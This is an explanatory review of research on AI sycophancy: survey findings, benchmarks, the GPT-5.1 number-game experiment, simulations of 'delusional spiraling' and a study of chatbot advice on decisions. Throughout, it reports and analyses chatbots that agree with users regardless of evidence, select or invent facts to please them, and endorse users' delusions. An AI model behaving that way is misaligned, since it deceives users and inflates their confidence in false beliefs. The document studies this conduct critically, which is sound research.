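# How agreement from AI affects human judgement and attention to contrary evidence

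## What agreement, confidence and contrary evidence mean here

AI sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to side with the user because of what the user said, whether or not the evidence supports the user. These systems are mostly chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on large bodies of text and then tune them on people's ratings of their answers. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers in this and related fields for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*. Of these researchers, 94% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, 89% agreed that this kind of tuning is its primary cause, and 75% thought that users prefer sycophantic answers. Fewer experiments address how this agreement affects users' judgement, and their results conflict.

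Suppose a manager at a furniture retailer wants to open a second warehouse. She describes the plan to an AI tool and says she thinks it is sound. The tool agrees, and she becomes more confident. Whether she should be more confident depends on what kind of agreement she got and what the tool would have said if the plan had been bad.

### Four forms of agreement

The simplest form of agreement is assent to a claim. For example, the tool confirms that the warehouse will pay for itself within two years, which somebody can check later. Validation is praise or approval of the manager or her reasoning. A reply that compliments her on having thought things through contains no information about rents or orders.

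In selective support, the reply presents mainly the facts that favour the plan. It states that delivery times affect repeat orders and that rents in the district are low, but omits that a third of current orders come from one contract that ends in June. Checking the reply for errors would find nothing, because every sentence is accurate. Retreat happens over several messages. The tool first points out that the lease runs for ten years and the sales forecast for two. The manager answers that she knows her business, and the tool drops the objection although she has supplied no new fact.

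These distinctions draw on the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed. They sorted sycophantic behaviours by target (the user's position, or the user as a person) and by how openly the output expresses the deference. Most of the papers (44) covered overt cases where a model contradicts a correct answer to match a user's error. Another 16 covered slanted framing and omission on matters of opinion, and only one covered outputs that lower the standard for a user's work without saying so. The surveyed researchers rated switching from a correct to an incorrect answer under pushback as the most sycophantic of 24 behaviours, but they disagreed widely about where sycophancy begins in less clear cases. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean full agreement.

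Results depend on which form of agreement a study measures. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model in its set. ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and for acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. An experiment on praise is therefore weak evidence of how omission affects a reader, at least until someone tests both.

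### How much a yes is worth

Agreement is often correct. A competent manager may bring mostly sound plans to the tool, and then yes is mostly the right answer; Ye and colleagues count agreement with accurate beliefs among the behaviours that are *not* sycophantic. What the manager needs to know is how much more probable a yes is when the plan is good than when it is bad. That number is the likelihood ratio, and it sets how far her belief should move:

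odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Suppose a tool approves 90% of sound plans and 60% of flawed ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. If the tool reviews 200 plans, half of them sound, it approves 90 sound plans and 60 flawed ones, so 60% of its 150 approvals are for sound plans. After an approval, a manager who was 50% confident that a plan was sound should become 60% confident, and one who was 70% confident should become about 78% confident. A rejection is rarer and is much stronger evidence. The tool rejects 10 sound plans and 40 flawed ones, so a manager who was 50% confident should drop to 20% after a rejection.

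A tool that approves 95% of good plans and 95% of bad ones has a ratio of 1. If half the plans it reviews are good, half the plans it approves will be good too, so its approval should not change anyone's confidence in a plan. Such a tool can still look reliable. If nine in ten of the manager's plans are good, nine in ten of the tool's approvals will prove correct, and she may well credit the tool for that record. She could discover the problem only by checking how it responds to bad plans.

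Sycophancy pushes the ratio towards 1, because a tool that follows the user's stated view will approve both the good and the bad plans she favours. Ignorance has the same effect, because a yes from a tool that cannot tell a good warehouse from a bad one is also uninformative. Changing an answer after the user speaks is not sycophantic in itself. If the manager replies to the objection about the lease with a signed break clause, the tool should withdraw the objection. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) makes the same point with a patient who changes her mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which is a response to evidence rather than sycophancy.

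Their benchmark tries to measure how much a model's answer depends on the user's attitude alone. It uses 349 claims on subjects from nutrition to history, with about 32 messages per claim in which the user sounds sceptical, neutral or convinced. Two other AI models estimate the probability of the claim expressed in each message and each reply. The researchers discard messages that contain substantive new evidence. For each claim, they then fit a line that predicts the reply's log-odds from the user's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of evidence). The score is the average slope times 100. A score of 0 means the user's attitude makes no difference. If a model's reply would express 50% to a user who sounds undecided, its reply to a user who sounds 90% sure would express about 65% at a score of 28 and about 82% at a score of 70.

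Models from late 2026 differ widely on this measure. In the August 2026 results for conversational questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored +1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol +7, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash +16 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 +28. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. On these tasks, flagship scores ranged from +17 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to +70 for GLM-5.2, with Claude Fable 5 at +19. So a manager who asks for a board memo on why the warehouse will be profitable probably gets less resistance than one who asks whether it will be. The score is a slope, not a rate of wrong answers. It covers only single messages in English, its size depends on which models do the judging, and a model that was simply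 stubborn would do well on it. Figures from real conversations are closer to a rate. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for earlier Claude models, which were sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Anthropic has since described sycophancy as markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The claims available for newer models are broader and don't include a sycophancy rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best scores so far on an automated audit of many behaviours, and Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, relays a similar claim from November 2026. Older figures are now out of date, including those from Cheng and colleagues' audit of 11 models, which The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely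 to apologize* describes. Sycophancy has not necessarily declined steadily since then, as it rose from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 and fell back with 3.0 in the tests of *The Granularity Gap* (2026).

### Seeking, noticing and weighing

Contrary evidence, which psychologists also call disconfirming evidence, is information that is more probable if a person's view is false than if it is true. A letter from the big customer ending its contract is contrary evidence for the manager. She can fail to attend to it in several ways, and an experiment that measures one may miss the others.

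Seeking contrary evidence means actively looking for it. She could ask the tool for the best case against the lease, or call a competitor who opened a second warehouse and later closed it. People often search differently. With a positive test strategy, they look at cases where they would expect a yes if their idea were right, such as retailers who expanded and did well. With selective exposure, they choose to read what supports their existing view. Looking at thriving retailers is reasonable, but it cannot show her how many others expanded in the same way and went out of business.

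Noticing means registering contrary evidence that is already in view. For example, the contract's end date may be in row 40 of the manager's own spreadsheet. If the tool's approval leads her to skim the sheet, she may miss the date even though she wasn't avoiding it. Researchers can test noticing by planting flaws in a document and counting the ones people find.

Weighing means deciding how far the evidence should move one's belief, and the likelihood ratio gives a standard for this. Suppose the letter is four times as probable if the plan is unsound as if it is sound. A manager who is 70% confident in her plan has odds of 7 to 3 in its favour. Dividing by four leaves 7 to 12, or about 37%. If she drops only to 60%, she has treated a likelihood ratio of 4 as though it were about 1.6. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation when people judge evidence against their view more harshly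 than evidence for it. Someone who reads every opposing article but dismisses them all would score well on a test of seeking and badly on a test of weighing.

Searching less after a yes can be reasonable, however. A much better tool might approve 90% of sound plans and 10% of flawed ones. Its yes would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise the manager's confidence that her plan is sound from 50% to 90%, at which point another week of checking may not be worthwhile. A yes from the tool with a ratio of 1.5 still leaves a 40% chance that the ten-year lease is a bad one, so stopping there seems hard to defend. We need to know how informative a tool's agreement was before we count a fall in searching against it.

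### Confidence and overconfidence

Confidence is the probability a person gives to their own answer or choice being right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a person is well calibrated, the answers they are 70% confident in are right 70% of the time. A person is overconfident when their confidence is higher than their accuracy.

A rise in confidence after an AI agrees is therefore weak evidence of error by itself. The manager who goes from 50% to 60% after agreement from the tool with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 has updated correctly, but if she goes to 75%, she is 15 points overconfident. People can also be underconfident. An uncertain decision-maker here means someone whose stated confidence is low, whatever their accuracy. Someone who gives 55% to answers that are right 80% of the time is both uncertain and badly calibrated, and justified agreement from an AI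 might improve their calibration.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student who got three of ten quiz questions right believes he got five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student believes her score is the best in the class but half the class scored higher. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. To measure it, researchers typically ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. Such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

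On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score and still underplace themselves, meaning they believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about everyone else's, so they rely on their prior expectations, and more so for other people than for themselves. For example, if someone expected scores of 5 out of 10 on a hard quiz and everyone, including her, scored 2, she might guess that she scored 3 and the others scored 4.

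Research on AI cannot separate overestimation from overprecision by asking people how sure they are of each answer, because being too sure that an answer is right is both at once. This is the most common method, used in about three quarters of the overestimation studies in Moore and Healy's review. The two errors could lead to different mistakes. A tool's agreement might raise the manager's forecast of the profit from her warehouse, or it might leave the forecast unchanged but narrow the range of profits she considers likely, so that she signs the lease without keeping a reserve.

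### Compared with what?

The measured effect of agreement on confidence depends on the comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that people end at 70% confidence without AI, 74% after using a neutral AI, 76% after an agreeing one and 66% after a challenging one. The effect of agreement is then 6 points compared with no AI, 2 points compared with a neutral AI and 10 points compared with a challenging AI.

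Comparing people who use an agreeing AI with people who use no AI measures the effect of the whole tool, including the agreement, any facts in the replies and the ten extra minutes spent thinking about the problem. A comparison with a neutral AI, which answers the same questions without taking sides, comes closest to isolating the effect of agreement. A comparison with an AI that argues against the user measures the full difference between agreement and disagreement, but doesn't show whether agreement raised people's confidence or disagreement lowered it.

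In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The three AIs had identical instructions on tone and format. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their perspectives than users of the challenging one, but did not differ significantly from users of the neutral one. With only the challenging AI for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that agreement makes people more certain, although the difference could be explained equally well by challenge making people less certain. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic AI also did not raise people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person, which are a rough check on overplacement.

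In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people had one conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and rated the support it gave them. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated it 0.39 standard deviations higher for giving confidence and clarity about next steps. They were rating the AI, and their ratings may not match how sure they were of their own views, which could be why the two results differ. The neutral AI was instructed to present multiple perspectives, so its users probably met some contrary considerations that users of the sycophantic AI did not. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from that omission as much as from the agreement.

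## The view that agreement creates confidence without knowledge

Some researchers think that an agreeing AI can make a careful person steadily more certain of a belief without bringing her any closer to the truth. They argue that this can happen even if she isn't vain, lazy or biased, as long as she takes the AI's replies for impartial reports about the world when the AI has picked them to fit what she said. Two teams published mathematical versions of this argument in February 2026. One version starts from a much older finding about how people test their guesses.

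### Looking for a yes

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Nearly all the wrong rules were narrower versions of the right one, such as "increasing by two".

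A student who guesses that the numbers must go up by two might try 8-10-12, hear that it fits, try 20-22-24, hear the same and announce his guess as the rule. The real rule requires only that the numbers go up, so every triple that fits his guess will get a yes. A triple like 2-4-7 would show him that he is wrong, because his guess predicts a no and the answer is yes. Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four triples on average, compared with eight for those who were right first time. Fifteen of the 22 who were wrong had tried no triple that conflicted with the ideas they were testing. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of their next triples fit the rule he had rejected.

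Wason described this as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where they expected a yes, and that this is often the best way to find out that one is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 shops open in a year and 50 thrive. An investor thinks that shops of one type thrive and others don't. There are 50 shops of that type, and 20 of them thrive. Her rule is therefore wrong about the 30 that fail and about 30 thriving shops of other types. If she visits a shop of her type, she has a 60% chance of finding an error. If she visits any other shop, her chance is about 3%, because only 30 of those 950 shops thrive. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests have this advantage whenever the thing to be predicted is uncommon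 and the guess covers about as many cases as the truth does.

The strategy fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, as it was in Wason's task. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials sell her products, when in fact any visual advertising would. Her television campaigns keep working, so she never learns that magazines would have worked too. She usually cannot know in advance that she is in this situation. Changing the task can help, however. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, people sorted triples into two classes, called DAX and MED, instead of into hits and misses. They proposed even fewer triples that they expected to break their rule, but they treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and tested both, and far more of them solved the problem.

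Positive testing is informative only when the result could count against the belief being tested. The investor learns something from visiting a shop of her chosen type because it may have failed. If an assistant sent her only to thriving shops of that type, she would learn nothing from the visits but would still feel that she had tested her belief.

### Examples that come from the guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a sycophantic AI as an assistant of this kind. In the model, a user assigns probabilities to several possible rules and states one of them to the AI. She is more likely to state a rule she thinks is more probable. An impartial AI ignores her statement and gives her an example drawn from the true rule, whereas a sycophantic AI gives her one drawn from the rule she stated. In both cases, she updates her probabilities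 as she should if the example were drawn from the true rule.

Suppose a narrow rule allows 10 triples, and a broader rule, which is the true one, allows those 10 and 90 others. The user thinks the two rules are equally likely and states the narrow one, so the AI offers a triple that fits it. She treats this triple as a random example of the true rule. A random example would be this triple 1 time in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 time in 100 under the broader one, so she applies a likelihood ratio of 10, and her belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second triple that fits raises it to 99%, and a third to 99.9%.

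She should have stayed at 50%. This AI would have offered three triples from inside the narrow rule whichever rule was true, so their likelihood ratio was 1. Her arithmetic is right, but it assumes an impartial AI, which would have produced three such triples in a row only once in 1,000 attempts. From that AI, they would have been strong evidence.

The result also shows that the average belief across users doesn't change. Suppose 1,000 users all start with 50% belief in the narrow rule. About 500 state the narrow rule, receive a triple that fits it and rise to 91%. The other 500 state the broader rule, and the AI draws from all 100 triples. About 450 of them get a triple that the narrow rule forbids, so their belief in it drops to zero. The remaining 50 get one that it allows and rise to 91%. That leaves 550 people at 91% and 450 at zero, which averages to exactly 50%. Batista and Griffiths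 prove that the average stays the same for any set of rules and any number of rounds. This is because the users, taken together, receive the mixture of examples that their beliefs led them to expect.

Each user's beliefs, though, have changed a lot. If the rounds continue, about half of the users become nearly certain of the narrow rule and the other half become certain of the broader one. The split would be the same if the narrow rule were true. With an impartial AI, 999 users in 1,000 would have ruled out the narrow rule after three examples.

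The claim about the average depends on users stating each guess in proportion to their confidence in it. Someone who is 60% sure of the narrow rule might instead state it every time, and the AI would then support it every time. In a group of such people, the average would change because everyone would become certain of the rule they favoured at the start, which is harmless if that rule is right.

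The result depends more on the assumption that the user treats the AI's triples as random draws from the true rule. If she thinks the AI chose a triple to fit her guess, she learns only that such triples are allowed. Both rules allow them, so her belief shouldn't change. The mathematics cannot show whether people take into account how the AI chose its triples.

### The number game with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested the model on 557 people, who played a version of Wason's game online with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. In each of two more rounds, the AI supplied a new triple, and the participant guessed and rated again. The change in confidence from the first rating to the last therefore reflects the AI's two triples. The researchers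 divided the participants among five versions of the AI, which differed only in their instructions.

| What the AI did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random: gave triples of even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming: gave triples that fit the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable: praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% | shown only in a chart |
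| Confirming: gave triples that fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default: ran the game with no instructions on how to choose triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who played with the default AI found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random triples. The gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 34) is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison in advance. The default group also became slightly more confident, even though 94% of them were wrong. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points for those shown confirming triples and fell by 15.8 for those shown disconfirming ones.

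Most of the difference in confidence between the groups comes from people who lost confidence. The random group's rating fell by 56.8 points on average, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher. All five groups gave their first rating after seeing the same triple, 2-4-6, so the others probably started about as high. People seem to have been fairly confident already, and the confirming AI seems to have changed that little. Batista and Griffiths write of manufactured certainty, but a rise of 5 to 10 points is much smaller than the jump from 50% to 99% that the model's user makes after two triples. The participants' confidence had less room to rise, and they may also have given the AI's examples less weight than she does.

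People discovered the rule most often when the evidence didn't depend on their guess. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that disconfirming triples would lead more people to the rule than confirming ones. The difference was in that direction, 14.1% against 8.4%, but was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the disconfirming group found the rule only half as often as the random group. One likely reason is that a triple such as 2-8-14 refutes "increasing by two" but suggests "increasing by six" and is still consistent with "even numbers in ascending order". A random triple such as 14-2-8 refutes all three. This fits the model quite well, since a disconfirming AI also chooses its examples based on the user's guess.

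Praise doesn't appear to have stopped people from finding the rule either. The agreeable AI flattered people throughout, and 11.8% of them found the rule, which is no worse than the rate for the default AI. This gives some support to the view, which attributes the problem to the choice of examples rather than to praise.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default AI behaves like one instructed to confirm. They infer this from participants' outcomes and don't report how many of the default AI's triples fit the participants' guesses. Their equivalence test is also loose. It allows differences of up to 11.9 points between discovery rates and 11.3 points between changes in confidence, which are larger than the rates and changes being compared. Discovery rates were also so low that a few more or fewer participants discovering the rule could change the order of the bottom three groups. Even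 the planned comparison between the default and disconfirming AIs only just reached significance, on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

Uneven dropout is another weakness. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who found the random triples baffling may have given up, but this probably can't explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group had left without a final guess and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times the default rate.

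It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the game. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the study for $1.10 and had no stake in the answer, and Batista and Griffiths say the result may differ for deep-seated beliefs. However, experiments on less abstract subjects, namely attitudes and personal conflicts (the latter described by Stanford University, 2026), also found that people became more certain they were right after using an agreeable AI. Unlike Wason's students, participants in the number game couldn't propose their own triples, so the experiment measures what happens when an AI controls the evidence, not whether agreement stops people from looking for more. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.1. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was close to neutral on conversational questions in the benchmark of Botas and colleagues, but that benchmark measures the stance of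 a reply rather than the choice of examples.

### A chatbot that reports only true facts

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) is about much more serious cases, in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. The paper describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. It examines whether sycophancy could produce such a spiral in a user who makes no errors of reasoning.

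Their simulated user is unsure about one claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion for or against the claim, choosing each side as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the claim. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
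3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks one of the two at random. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and it may make the fact up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as if the chatbot were impartial, and the next round begins.

The chatbot's only goal is to please the user in the current round. Chandra and colleagues varied how often it was sycophantic, from 0% to 100% of the time in steps of 10%, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user at any point became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. Each reported fact multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so she reaches 99% after hearing 12 more facts for the false side than for the true side.

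With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate rises with sycophancy and is significantly higher even when the chatbot is sycophantic in one round out of ten. When it is always sycophantic, the rate reaches 50%, because its replies contain no information about the world and the user becomes certain of whichever side she favoured early on. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot caused spirals too, but fewer at every setting, so the feedback between the user's opinion and the sycophantic chatbot's replies accounts for some of the spirals.

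To test whether stopping the chatbot from making things up would prevent spirals, Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophant that reports only true facts but chooses which of the two to report. Spirals became less frequent, but their rate still rose with sycophancy and was again significantly above the rate for an impartial chatbot when sycophancy was set to 10%.

A single round shows how a true fact can mislead. Suppose the furniture manager says that she believes in her warehouse plan, and the chatbot is always sycophantic but always truthful. It draws two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the plan if the plan is sound and a 40% chance if it is unsound. It reports a supporting fact whenever it has one:

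chance of a supporting fact if the plan is sound = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

chance of a supporting fact if the plan is unsound = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

The correct likelihood ratio for the supporting fact is therefore 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.31. A trusting manager uses 1.5 because she thinks the chatbot picked the fact at random. If she starts at 50% confidence, she rises to 60% when she should rise only to 57%.

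She makes a larger error when the chatbot reports a fact against the plan. It does so only when both facts are against the plan, which has a probability of 0.36 if the plan is unsound and 0.16 if it is sound. She should therefore apply a ratio of 2.25 against the plan, but she again applies 1.5. Her confidence that the plan is sound falls from 50% to 40%, when it should fall to 31%.

These errors add up. Suppose the plan is unsound and she defends it for 100 rounds. She hears about 64 supporting facts and 36 opposing ones, all true. Taking them at face value, she arrives at odds of more than 80,000 to 1 that the plan is sound. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose its facts could conclude from the same replies that the odds are more than 100,000 to 1 that it is unsound. The 36 opposing facts are strong evidence against the plan, because a sycophantic chatbot gives one only when it can find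 no supporting fact. She misses this because she doesn't know how the chatbot selects its facts.

### A user who knows about the sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues next simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every degree of sycophancy as equally likely, and after each reply she updates both her estimate of the chatbot's sycophancy and her belief about the claim. On average, she estimates the sycophancy well. If the chatbot is very sycophantic, she learns to discount its replies, and her confidence in the claim stays near 50%. If it is only slightly sycophantic, she takes its replies seriously and moves towards the truth.

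She still spirals more often than she would with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that makes up facts, her rate was significantly higher than with the impartial one at settings from 10% to 50%, and it declined from 60% upwards, where the flattery becomes easy to spot. With the truthful sycophant, it was significantly higher at every setting from 20% up. The truthful sycophant misled her more often than the one that made up facts, probably because selecting true facts is harder to detect than inventing false ones, as Chandra and colleagues suggest. They compare this to a prosecutor who can get a judge to convict more often even though the judge knows exactly how he selects his evidence.

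The effect is much larger for trusting users than for informed ones, however. The trade publication PPC Land points out that the chart for trusting users runs up to 60% and the chart for informed users only to 1.5%. The second figure must be small because an informed user, whose picture of the chatbot is right on average, is well calibrated. When she reaches 99% confidence in a claim, she is right at least 99 times for each time she is wrong. In 1,000 conversations about a true claim and 1,000 about a false one, she can be confident and right at most 1,000 times, so she can be confident and wrong only about 10 times, or in 1% of the conversations about the false claim. This calibration holds across the whole range of settings, though her rate of confident error at a particular setting can be somewhat higher.

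The phrase "Even in Ideal Bayesians" in the title therefore covers two different results. A user who reasons perfectly but wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial can be in great danger. For a user who allows for sycophancy from the start, the added risk is about one conversation in a hundred or less. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair argument about public health, but a risk this small gives an individual user much less reason to worry.

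Real people may fall anywhere between these two users, or do worse than both. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. In other studies they cite, some people became sceptical when they noticed the flattery, while others accepted or even liked it.

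### How far the simulations carry over

These conversations were simulated without human participants, so they show what would follow from the assumptions, not how often it happens. The estimate of how sycophantic real chatbots are also looks too high. Chandra and colleagues take a rough figure of 50% to 70% from SycEval, the benchmark of factual rebuttals. But SycEval counts any change of answer towards the user, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Batista and Griffiths report that models in SycEval were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but went from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects facts to please the user, which is the rate the simulation needs. The lower sycophancy settings, which predict less harm, are probably more relevant, particularly for newer models.

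The simulated user also learns about the claim only from the chatbot. In the example of the unsound plan, each reply from the truthful sycophant moves the trusting manager towards the false belief by 0.28 of a fact on average (64 supporting replies minus 36 opposing ones, per 100). An impartial fact from elsewhere, such as one learned by calling a competitor, moves her back by 0.2 on average. One outside fact per reply would slow her drift considerably, and two would reverse it. The prediction of a spiral therefore depends on whether people who have an agreeing AI keep seeking information from other sources.

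Some evidence supports the assumption that influence runs both ways. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (April 2026) analyses the chat logs of people with delusional beliefs and reports that chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the people in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which the chatbot's messages influence the person's later ones, as well as the reverse, fit the logs much better than one without that influence. But these conversations had already gone wrong, so they can't show how common such feedback is among ordinary users, and a good fit doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the beliefs.

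Logs of this kind also show chatbot behaviour that neither model includes. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for example by telling one that his idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. They sometimes dismissed contrary evidence when the user brought it up. A chatbot that does this changes how the user weighs evidence as well as which evidence she sees. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's own biases and liking for flattery to the mathematics, and finds that her opinion can then settle on either of two opposed interpretations, one of them delusional. This may be closer to the severe cases, but it doesn't support the simpler models' more interesting claim that a user without any such weakness can be misled.

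In both February models, simulated users who start out undecided become nearly certain on opposite sides, and those who already lean one way tend to go further in that direction. Researchers can test whether this happens with real people. If they trust an agreeing AI as the simulated users do, those with opposite initial leanings should move further apart after consulting it. However, one large experiment found that AI advice brought their choices closer together.

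## The view that AI advice informs more than it flatters

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) argue that chatbots, even when they take a user's side, mention things the user had not considered often enough for their advice to improve people's choices on balance. They accept that chatbots are sycophantic and that sycophancy pushes people further towards what they already favour, but they think the useful information in an ordinary reply outweighs this effect.

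One participant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and leaned towards savings. The chatbot agreed with nearly everything the participant wrote and gave three reasons for caution, including peace of mind. But it also said that the fund might earn more and suggested an 80/20 split, and the participant put $200 into the fund. Nobody can know what this person would have done alone, so the researchers compared thousands of such decisions with decisions that people made without a chatbot.

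### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 adults in the United States in March 2026. Each person made 10 decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The set came from another team's earlier study, so the researchers could not pick tasks that favoured a particular result. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect real payments, usually of a few dollars.

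In one task, 100 people guessed the weight of a bucket of sand, and the true weight is the average of all their guesses. Ann reports that the 25 people she heard from guessed 30 pounds on average, and Bob reports an average of 70 pounds from the other 75 people. Participants could earn $3 by coming within two pounds of the answer, which is 60. Seven of the 30 tasks have a correct answer. In the others, the best choice depends at least partly on the participant's preferences or on what other people do. In the dictator game, for example, participants have $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever they send doubles, but it has a 10% chance of never arriving.

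After reading about a task, participants clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning, such as "send little or nothing" or "send a substantial amount". The computer then randomly assigned them to decide immediately, or to talk first to either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Everyone experienced all three conditions over the ten tasks. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o, with instructions to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

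To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up in the tasks and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones the chatbot raised. The share of points that supported the user's leaning was 62% in the baseline chats and 77% in the more sycophantic chats. Four research assistants checked a sample of 160 chats and agreed with Claude's marks 79% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The baseline chatbot's sycophancy therefore consisted mostly of favoring points that supported the user, and it was moderate, since more than a third of the chatbot's points went against the user's leaning.

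### Opposite leanings moved closer together

For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up, and called this distance polarisation:

polarisation = average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

To combine dollars, pounds and percentages, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices in that task among people who had no chat. Suppose the standard deviation in the dictator game is $1 and the results match the average across all tasks. Without a chat, people who lean towards a large gift would send $1.03 more than people who lean towards a small one. After a baseline chat, the generous group would send 11 cents less and the other group 10 cents more, shrinking the gap by about a fifth, to 81 cents.

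The table compares both kinds of chat with no chat. Changes are in standard deviations, before any adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

| | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices between opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap in confidence that the best choice lies on the "more" side | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
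| Certainty about the choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The baseline chat narrowed the gap in choices in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only 10. In one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, the gap widened, and that change was marginally significant.

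The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or betraying him. Nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating may cooperate, so almost any random change of mind will bring that group closer to those who lean towards betrayal. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with ratings of how sure people were that an option was right, the reduction fell to 0.13, which was still clearly different from zero.

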